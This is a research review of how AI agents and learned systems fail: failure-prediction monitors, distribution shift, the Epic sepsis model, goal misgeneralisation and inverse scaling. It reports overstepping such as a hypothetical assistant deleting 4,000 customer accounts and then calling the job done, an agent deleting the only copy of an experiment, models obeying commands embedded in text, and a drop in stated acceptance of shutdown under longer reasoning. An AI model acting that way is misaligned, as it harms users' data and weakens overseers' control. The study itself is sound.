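Task difficulty can dominate this kind of data, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found for programs that predict, while an agent is working, whether it will fail. These programs are usually scored by the chance that they assign a higher risk to a failed run than to a successful one. Guessing scores 0.5, and published scores often lie between 0.85 and 0.94. A predictor given only each agent's failure rate on each task, with no information about the run in progress, scored up to 0.945. It scored exactly 0.5 when failed runs were compared with successful runs of the same task by the same agent. Monitors that used the early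 part of the run scored 0.50 to 0.55 on that comparison, far below the 0.84 to 0.93 at which stopping bad runs early would start to be worthwhile.

Planting errors in a model's history can show whether early errors cause later ones, separately from how hard the task is. In an experiment summarised by Wang, Wen and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan that a task needed, then inserted wrong earlier outputs into the history. Later accuracy dropped. The task was no harder than before, so the wrong history must have caused the drop. A longer history can do harm even without planted errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, cites a study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history. The agents lost track of the objective and repeated unproductive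 actions.

Repeated runs of the same task offer a more natural test. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 office and software tasks three times each. In 515 combinations of model and task, the same model succeeded on some runs and failed on others, so neither its ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference. Lee defined a task's usual path as the set of tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. Successful runs kept closer to this path than failed ones. Once an agent called a tool off the path, the chance that its next call was also off the path rose by 22.7 percentage points, more than doubling.

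That increase is much smaller than the one in the TRAVERSE data, though the two measure different things, since an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake. Lee calls the result causal because only random variation separates runs of the same model on the same task. But that doesn't establish that unusual tool calls made some of the runs fail. An agent whose work has already gone wrong may use unusual tools, and the gap between successful and failed runs became detectable only in the last part of the run, which fits that explanation. The finding also covers only the mixed combinations, which produced about 15% of the failed runs. The rest came from models that failed a task all three times.

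In both Lee's result and the failure-prediction study, the early steps barely distinguish runs that will fail from other runs of the same task by the same model. But the TRAVERSE annotators often found the first mistake early, at a median of step 7 in failed computer-use runs with a median length of 24. These results are compatible if many runs contain an early mistake and only some of those runs recover. An early mistake would then be a poor predictor of failure, and what the agent does afterwards would matter more.

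Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests how well an agent can run a simulated vending-machine business over very long runs, which can exceed 20 million tokens. Each decision is simple, but every model tested had runs that derailed, including the strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did very well on others. Typically the agent misread its situation, for instance by assuming that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then went into unrelated loops or abandoned the business. The breakdowns generally came well after the model's memory had filled, so a full memory doesn't explain them. The same model could also run the business well, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain them either. The misreading came first, but these results are for 2025 models, and nobody corrected the misreading in a derailed run to see whether the business recovered.

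### Whether stronger models catch more of their own errors

METR's finding that newer models adapted to mistakes more than older ones did is encouraging, but it comes from transcripts of only 63 runs. In most tests, models' ability to detect errors depends heavily on outside help. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of more than 1,500 papers, conclude that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without external evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study by Kraishan in which agents flagged an explicit error message from a faulty tool in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. They also cite *CUA-Recovery*, which places agents in 2,250 desktop sessions that have already gone wrong. The best result for recognising the error was 44%.

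Stronger agents may also fail in ways that are harder to see from outside. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the signals separating failed from successful runs of the same task were clearer for weaker agents. This fits the view that failures become rarer and harder to catch as agents get stronger, although the finding is about automatic monitors, not whether agents notice their own errors.

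Finding a mistake in another agent's finished run should be easier than catching one's own midway, since the outcome and all the consequences are visible. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on this with the TRAVERSE benchmark. The models had to find the first mistake in each failed run and to judge whether a run had failed. The table shows their F1 scores for judging whether a run had failed. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged runs that had really failed) with recall (the share of failed runs that the model flagged).

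| | Software engineering | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 306 of 600 | 541 of 721 | 38 of 102 |
| First mistake located exactly, range of six models | 7–27% | 23–32% | 37–63% |
| Best F1 for detecting failure | 70% | 88% | 80% |
| F1 from calling every run a failure | 68% | 86% | 54% |

The models did best on science, where runs are shortest. They often located a mistake closely but not exactly. GPT-5.5, for example, came within three steps of it in 49% of software runs. The researchers conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. However, the last row, calculated from the number of failed runs, shows that in the two larger domains the best model barely beat a rule that calls every run a failure. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were sound. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the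 failures.

Rahman and colleagues infer that larger scale doesn't make models better at locating first mistakes. The only two models from the same family give mixed support for this. Gemini 3 Flash, the lighter model, located slightly more first mistakes than Gemini 3.1 Pro in computer use (32% against 30%), but fewer in software engineering (12% against 27%) and science (50% against 58%). All six models are recent, so the comparison doesn't show whether this skill has improved across generations.

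The researchers did show that a small model can learn to locate the first mistake in a run. They trained Scout, which has 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs from software engineering and computer use. Scout first imitated written analyses that judged each step correctly, then produced its own analyses and received a reward when its verdicts matched the labels. Because about 91% of steps are correct, a model that approves everything looks accurate. On failed runs, the researchers therefore multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout approved by the share of wrong steps that it caught, so a model that approves everything scores zero. They report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the far larger models do, including in science, which its training left out.

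Scout also helped agents finish more tasks. An agent attempted each task several times, Scout scored the attempts, and the researchers kept the one it rated highest. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on the science tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the attempt instead, success was 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 75.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini there is about five tasks. Most of Scout's training data also came from terminal work.

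The gain matters because agents are poor at making this choice themselves. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten leading agents in which extra attempts didn't reliably improve results, partly because the agents couldn't tell which attempts had solved the task. But choosing among finished attempts improves only the answer. If a rejected attempt deleted a customer's files or sent a payment on a live system, the harm has already happened, and every extra attempt adds to the risk. To prevent such harm, a verifier would have to stop the agent before the irreversible step, which requires a reliable signal early in the run. At that stage, the monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested did little better than guessing.

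## Inputs that differ from the training data

Scout, the small model that finds mistakes in agents' runs, was trained on software and computer-use tasks but also did well on scientific tasks, which were not in its training data. Learned systems often transfer less well. They are trained on a particular collection of examples and usually tested on examples from the same collection, so a good score is weak evidence of how they will do on inputs from elsewhere.

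Statisticians treat the collection as a sample from a probability distribution over pairs, each made of an input x and the right answer y. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one behind the cases the system meets in use. The probability of a pair splits in two ways, and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y given x) = p(y) × p(x given y)

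| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the inputs | p(y given x) | A spam filter gets a new user, who receives different mail but agrees with the old users about what is spam |
| Label shift | p(y), how often each outcome occurs | p(x given y) | A disease alert moves to a hospital where the disease is more common but looks the same |
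| Concept shift, or posterior drift | p(y given x), the right answer for a given input | Often p(x) | Two hospitals define a disease differently, so the same patient record counts as a case in only one of them |

Under covariate shift, the correct answer for each input stays the same, so a system that had learned the true rule for every input would still answer correctly. Real systems learn the rule only approximately, and least accurately where they had few training examples. Concept shift is harder to deal with because a system cannot learn the new rule from any amount of data from the old setting.

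Label shift can change how far people should trust a system even if the system behaves as before. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 2.2% of patients had sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, at one US health system and 7.1% at another. If an alert caught 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 12% of other patients at both, 10% of its alerts would be correct at the first health system and 28% at the second.

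Differences from the training data also build up over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008–2010. The study estimates that, for every 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, the model would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. An error rate weights these eight extra errors equally, though the missed case could easily do more harm than the seven false alarms together.

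### A ceiling on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how much error a classifier trained in one setting could make in another. They considered classifiers that answer yes or no, and proved a limit for every classifier h in the family from which the developer chooses:

error of h in use ≤ error of h in the training setting + D + λ

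D measures how different the two sets of inputs are for this family of classifiers. Two classifiers in the family may disagree on a larger share of inputs in one set than in the other, and D is the largest such gap for any pair. λ is the lowest combined error, in training and in use, that any single classifier in the family achieves. A large λ means no classifier in the family does well in both settings.

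The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, the one that achieves λ. In use, h can be wrong only where that classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in use at most D more often than in the training setting, and in the training setting they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The limit is therefore the sum of h's training error, D and λ. If h has a 2% error in training, D is 10% and λ is 3%, the error in use is at most 15%.

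The 15% is an upper limit, and the true error could be 1%. Developers usually can't compute this limit, because λ depends on the right answers in the new setting, which they don't have. They can estimate how far apart the old and new inputs are without those answers, by training a classifier to distinguish them. Ben-David and colleagues therefore describe their guarantee as relative to the best joint classifier rather than absolute. The guarantee also counts all errors equally, so it doesn't limit how severe they can be.

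The bound doesn't settle whether larger models are safer when inputs differ from the training data. Adding classifiers to the family never raises λ, because there are more candidates for a rule that works in both settings. It also never lowers D, because there are more pairs that might disagree. If the family can tell old inputs from new ones perfectly, D can reach 100%, and the bound then allows any error rate.

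### Shift that a system causes itself

Ben-David and colleagues take the new setting as given, but an agent's actions help determine which situations, or states, it meets next. The consequences are easy to study in imitation learning, where a learner trains to copy an expert's actions. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver trains only on the states that driver reached. If it drifts towards the edge of the road, it may have no example of how to get back.

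Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. Let e be the learner's average chance per step of departing from the expert's choice, measured on the expert's states. A task has T steps, and each can cost at most 1. Until its first mistake the learner stays in states that the expert could have reached, so e applies. After the mistake, e is no guide, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most T × e, and the mistake costs at most T:

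extra cost compared with the expert ≤ (T × e) × T = e × T²

For 100 steps and a 0.1% error rate, the average loss is at most 10 steps. It reaches 10 only if all the mistakes happen on the first step, with a 10% chance of a mistake there that loses all 100 steps. If every step has the same 0.1% risk and no run recovers, the average loss is about 4.9 steps.

The even case also shows how severity can grow with the length of a task. About 9.5% of 100-step runs contain a mistake, and those runs lose 51 steps on average. At 200 steps, the figures are 18% and 104 steps. Doubling the length roughly doubles both the share of failed runs and the steps lost per failed run, so the total number of steps lost almost quadruples, though the system is no worse at any single step.

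Ross and colleagues' remedy is to train the learner on the states that its own errors lead to. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the current learner act and records the states it reaches. The expert then states the right action for each, DAgger adds these answers to all the earlier examples, and the learner trains again on the whole set. The cycle repeats many times. For a learner with an error rate of e on its own states, they prove that

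extra cost compared with the expert ≤ u × T × e

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can put things right at once, u is about 1 and the limit for 100 steps at 0.1% is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u is 100 and the limit returns to 10. DAgger's own guarantee adds a term that doesn't grow with T.

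The comparison between 10 and 0.1 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates apply to different states. A learner that errs on 0.1% of the expert's states may err more often on the states it reaches itself, some of which are harder. DAgger also doesn't reduce u. Training can teach an agent what to do after it deletes a file, but if that was the only copy, even an expert can't recover it.

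### When the quadratic growth disappears

DAgger needs an expert who will answer questions throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible. Recorded demonstrations are much easier to get, but researchers commonly assumed that relying on them meant accepting the T² growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of this growth came from how people trained the learner and analysed the results.

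Foster and colleagues train the learner with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The older argument multiplied the error per step by T to get the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run, as if every mistake fell in a different run. Foster and colleagues instead bound the difference between the learner's whole runs and the expert's directly. With n recorded runs, their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n and doesn't grow with T. A run that goes wrong contains at most T mistakes, so the bound on total mistakes grows with T, not T².

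Their limit is roughly T × (log of the number of candidate rules) / n. If the log term divided by n is 0.001, the limit for a 100-step task is 0.1, compared with 10 under the older analysis, ignoring constants. This matches DAgger's best-case improvement without requiring the learner to query the expert.

The result holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner's candidate rules include the expert's, and the learner applies what it learns at one step to the others. If the learner uses a separate rule for every step, the T² growth returns. It also returns in general if the expert's choices vary, unless mistakes are recoverable in a sense much like the small u required for DAgger.

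Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, with scores scaled so that longer tasks weren't worth more. The gap between the learner's score and the expert's didn't grow with task length, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly. A simplified test with text generation gave a similar but less clear result. Language models use the same parameters for every token, but people don't write the same sentence every time, so ordinary text is closer to the case of an expert whose choices vary. The analysis also assumes that the learner works in the same environment as the expert, so it covers only shifts that the learner causes. The streaks of wrong steps in the TRAVERSE runs would fit such a shift, but hard tasks could produce them too.

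### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. It was a logistic regression, a simple model by current standards that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

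Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the same score used for the failure predictors, but here it measures how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above those without, and guessing again scores 0.5. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations there and got 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies covering 11 sites and got 0.65. Scores at the sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

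Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the discrepancy to how sepsis was defined, although the patients also differed from those the model had learned from. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, while his team used clinical criteria. That is closer to concept shift, since the same record could count as sepsis under one definition and not under the other. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it used a definition he thought was less useful.

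Even with one definition, the score depends on which predictions are counted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan in three ways.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
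| Only those before any sign that clinicians were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The patients and the hospital are the same in every row, so distribution shift can't explain the differences. Kamran and colleagues point to label leakage, in which the inputs reveal the answer. The model's inputs reflected clinicians' orders, so some of its apparent skill may have come from doctors who had already recognised the illness. Earlier predictions were also based on less data, which would lower the score in the last row even without leakage.

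Differences between hospitals are better evidence of shift, because the model and the definition of sepsis stayed the same. In one network of nine hospitals, the model's AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. A change in frequency alone leaves AUROC unchanged, so patients with and without sepsis must have been harder to tell apart at the hospitals with more sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions, perhaps because sepsis is hard to distinguish from other signs in sicker people.

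Because the sepsis model was widely adopted, one outside event could disrupt many hospitals at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

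Some of the increase was reasonable because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure whether the alerts were right, and the change was uneven among the smaller hospitals. Still, a tool built by one hospital would have overloaded only that hospital's nurses. When hospitals share a model, the same mistake can affect more of them, which makes the mistake more severe without making the model less accurate.

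Epic's second version suggests that a developer can recover much of the lost performance. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees and can represent more complicated patterns than the first version. All four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues adjusted it to their own past patients before using it. Over 227,091 encounters, it scored higher than the old version at every site, with scores of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. The more complex model did better, but it also had local training and different inputs. The study can't separate these effects because no site ran the new version without adjustment.

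The new model still needed different thresholds at different health systems. The score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 at one and 37 at another, so a threshold copied between them would miss far more patients or raise far more alarms than expected. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients didn't have sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, and 95 had the new one.

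Medical alerts can also shift the data. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if the record showed such orders. An alert could therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates didn't change after the new model was introduced, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind, although the old model had already been raising alerts at the same hospitals.

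### Whether scale helps

The most orderly evidence about scale comes from experiments on image classifiers. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on images from its training distribution and on shifted ones. The shifts included newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object, satellite pictures from later years and wildlife camera images from new places. For most shifts, a model's accuracy on ordinary images predicted its accuracy on shifted images almost exactly. On one newly collected test set, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation across 1,060 models, once the researchers rescaled the accuracies to spread out values near 0% and 100%.

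The line usually lay below equal accuracy, so models did worse on the shifted images. Changing a model's size, training it longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it. Larger and better-trained models therefore made fewer errors on unfamiliar images too, but they still made more errors on those than on familiar ones.

If the gap on the rescaled axes stays constant as models become more accurate, unfamiliar inputs cause a growing share of the errors. Suppose a model gets 90% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 78% on unfamiliar ones. On a line parallel to equality, a model with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs then gets 96.5% on unfamiliar ones. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, the overall error rate falls from 11.2% to 1.2%, but the share of errors caused by unfamiliar inputs rises from 20% to 28%. If those errors do more damage than the others, conditional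 severity (the average damage per error) rises while expected harm falls.

The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Training first on a larger, more varied set of images also changed the relation for the wildlife cameras but not for the satellite pictures. More data of the same kind and more varied data can thus have different effects, and "scale" usually means both.

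A system's confidence can also become less reliable on inputs that differ from its training data. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, corrupted images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell and calibration worsened. A standard correction that had made the models well calibrated on ordinary images failed on the distorted ones. In the study's simplest test, most methods still reported high confidence on images from a wholly different collection, for which none of the possible answers was right.

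At medium to strong distortion, doubling the width of the networks made them no more accurate and no better calibrated. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

Misplaced confidence can make errors more severe because many safeguards rely on the system's confidence to catch them. Suppose a system handles 1,000 unfamiliar cases, gets 300 wrong, and sends any case where its confidence is below 90% to a person. If its confidence drops along with its accuracy, the person sees most of the 300 errors. If its confidence stays above 90% on every case, the person sees none of them, and the errors take effect.

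These experiments date from 2021 and earlier and tested image classifiers that had mostly learned from a single dataset. Today's language models learn from so much text that outsiders can rarely tell whether a given problem is new to them. Researchers can try to get around this by comparing a model's scores on problems published before its training data ends with its scores on equally hard problems published afterwards. But a lower score on the newer set could mean either that the model handles new material badly or that it had memorised answers to the old problems. The time horizon OpenAI measures on its internal work has grown more slowly than the one METR measures on tidier tasks. This is consistent with a gap between performance on benchmarks and in real use, but the internal work may simply be harder.

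## Systems that stay capable while pursuing the wrong aim

The sepsis model and the image classifiers became less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. An agent can also fail on such inputs by pursuing, as skilfully as before, a goal its developers did not want. Both failures are cases of brittle generalisation, in which a system does well on inputs like its training data but badly after a change that a person would easily handle.

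Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. A classifier that has seen cows mostly in fields may learn to look for grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. They suspect that it is common to learning systems in general, including animals and people.

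Underspecification occurs when several rules fit the training data equally well, so models with equal test scores behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat it as a threat to trust in test results. If every cow in the data stands on grass and no other animal does, the rules "cow-shaped" and "on grass" both score 100% on the training data and on any test set from the same source. If one cow in ten stands elsewhere in use, the first rule still finds every cow, while the second misses 10% of them. The test cannot show which rule the model learned, because the model learns whichever one the training method finds more easily and both get the same score.

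Goal misgeneralisation applies to agents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. They use the term for an agent that keeps its capabilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. Their definition has two conditions: the agent earns little reward in the new setting, and

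probability of its actions if it pursues some goal > probability of its actions if it follows a fixed program without a goal

In a small grid maze, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a path came from a goal-pursuing agent. It was more than 99.9% for a path that led reliably to where the goal used to be, and 7% for a path that got stuck when the starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger settings, so elsewhere they relied on watching what the agents did.

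### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a simple two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks to play it from the screen image, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the networks could not succeed by memorising a few routes. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

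The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still moved through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. On every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues expect agents in such cases to pick up whichever aim is easier to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features or brings reward more often.

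In a further test, the researchers made the wall at the end passable. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the system that estimates how promising a situation is rated standing at the wall highest, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Training with a correct reward had thus produced two wrong aims in one agent, moving right and reaching the wall.

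Other games gave similar results. In one, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of the keys.

A success rate can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about preventing it, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

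The failure was also easy to fix once its cause was known. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them everywhere. The original training levels had varied in every respect except the coin's position, and a developer who doesn't suspect that the position matters has no reason to vary it.

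### One misread instruction, two assistants

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous than capability failure. An agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. This suggests that mistakes grow with capability, since a strong system that is confused completes the wrong task instead of stopping or acting aimlessly as a weak one would. CoinRun can't test this, because an agent that dies on the way and an agent that runs past the coin both score zero. The definition of goal misgeneralisation can't settle it either, because it excludes systems without skills, however often they misunderstand.

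When two systems misunderstand an instruction in the same way, the more capable one can make a much larger mistake. Suppose a shop tells its assistant to "remove inactive customers", meaning from the mailing list, and both a weak assistant and a strong one take it to mean the customer database. The weak assistant writes a faulty command, gets an error message and gives up, and the shop loses a few minutes. The strong assistant deletes 4,000 accounts along with their order histories, checks that the totals agree and reports that the job is done.

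The strong assistant should also misread instructions less often. Suppose the weak one misreads 10% of instructions and completes 5% of the jobs it attempts, while the strong one misreads 1% and completes 90%.

| Per 1,000 instructions | Weak assistant | Strong assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Misread | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong jobs completed | 5 | 9 |
| Right jobs completed | 45 | 891 |
| Right jobs for each wrong one | 9 | 99 |

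The strong assistant completes more wrong jobs than the weak one, although it misreads a tenth as many instructions. To do no more damage, it would have to misread fewer than 0.56% of them. But it also does about twenty times as much useful work, so it completes one-eleventh as many wrong jobs for each useful one. Being better at finishing jobs raises right and wrong completions alike. If each assistant finishes the same share of the jobs it understands and the jobs it misreads, the ratio of wrong to right completions depends only on how often it misreads.

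An assistant that already finishes 90% of its jobs can't do much more harm by finishing the rest, but its rate of misreading can keep falling. For a fixed set of tasks, the total damage from mistakes should therefore grow most while systems go from rarely finishing a job to usually finishing it, then fall as their understanding improves.

This conclusion may not hold. A competent wrong result may take longer to discover, because a strong assistant leaves a tidy database and a confident report instead of the error message a weak one would leave. Failing halfway can also do damage, as when an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of an experiment. Finally, the conclusion assumes that stronger systems misread less, but researchers have found tasks on which they did worse.

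### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Inverse scaling is a fall in performance on a task as models get larger or train on more data. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find examples. Entrants submitted 99 sets of questions, and the organisers tested them on series of models whose training took between 10^18 and 10^23 arithmetic operations. They awarded 11 third prizes. No entry won a higher prize, partly because many entries didn't show that the failure would have serious consequences in real use.

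McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes. The table gives an example of each, with results from models that came later or were larger.

| Suspected cause | Example task | Typical error of larger models | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instruction | End a famous quotation with a different word | Give the usual ending | GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model |
| Imitation of human mistakes | Judge a valid logical inference | Reject it | GPT-4 was nearly perfect |
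| An easier task resembles the real one | Answer a question containing "not" | Answer as if "not" were absent | The largest PaLM model did slightly better than the one before it, but worse than the smallest |
| Correct but misleading examples | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by how it turned out | GPT-4 scored 100% |

The third cause closely matches the argument about weak and strong assistants. In one question, models must choose whether a beagle is not a type of "dog" or not a type of "pigeon". Small models can't handle the format and guess, so they are right about half the time. Larger ones understand enough to connect beagles with dogs but miss the negation, so they consistently choose "dog". McKenzie and colleagues predicted that models would later become capable enough to do the real task. In another of these tasks, some larger models round to decimal places when told to round to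 significant figures, which the researchers describe as a form of goal misgeneralisation.

Larger models did reach that stage on many of the tasks. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the eleven prize-winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters, and found that performance fell and then rose again on six of them as the models grew. McKenzie and colleagues count seven, though on three of these the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat on every task.

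On one task, the trend reversed in the opposite direction. Models had to repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying any command it contained. They improved up to about 10^21 training operations, then got worse because they had learned to follow commands and began to obey the ones in the sentence. The worst performers were among the models with extra training in following instructions. McKenzie and colleagues thought this weakness would probably keep growing with scale unless training taught models to tell instructions from other text.

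Newer studies still find inverse scaling, but only on some tasks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse on 115 benchmark problems, or 7.7% of the total. On these, smaller Llama models scored 48–68% and larger ones 41–54%. The paper attributes this to how the models were prompted, not to a limit on their ability. Some of the gap must also be due to chance, because the 115 were picked out of roughly 1,500 problems for showing larger models behind, and a few would do so by luck. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared models that process both images and text. It found inverse scaling in at least three of four model families for 13 combinations of dataset and skill, and in exactly two families for 29 more. Five of the 13 come from a single benchmark of visual perception, including jigsaw puzzles and judging a scene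 from several viewpoints.

### Longer reasoning

Developers can also usually make a model stronger by letting it write out more intermediate reasoning before it answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where more reasoning makes the answers worse, using nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The simplest task that Gema and colleagues set states that someone has, for example, an apple and an orange, adds between one and five irrelevant pieces of mathematics or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. When the distractions were mathematical, Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little or no reasoning and 85–90% with long reasoning. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractions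 fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. They also worded trivial questions to look like famous puzzles such as the birthday paradox. Models often recognised the puzzle and capably applied its complicated solution instead of answering the trivial question.

The ranking by length is hard to interpret because mistakes may make answers longer. Harder questions can't explain the trend, since Gema and colleagues compared answers to the same question. They also instructed models to reason for a set length, which is a better test of cause and effect, and the results were more mixed. Claude Opus 4 got worse with both kinds of distraction, whereas OpenAI's o3 was stable with mathematical distractions and improved with code. Most of the tasks are synthetic, and the researchers concede that results may differ in realistic use.

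Longer reasoning sometimes changed models' answers about their own aims. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed no objection to being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned for longer, while o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend, and multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do.

Reasoning models mostly don't do worse on the prize-winning tasks from 2023 when they reason for longer. The two kinds of inverse scaling therefore seem to have different causes, and a model may overcome one but not the other.

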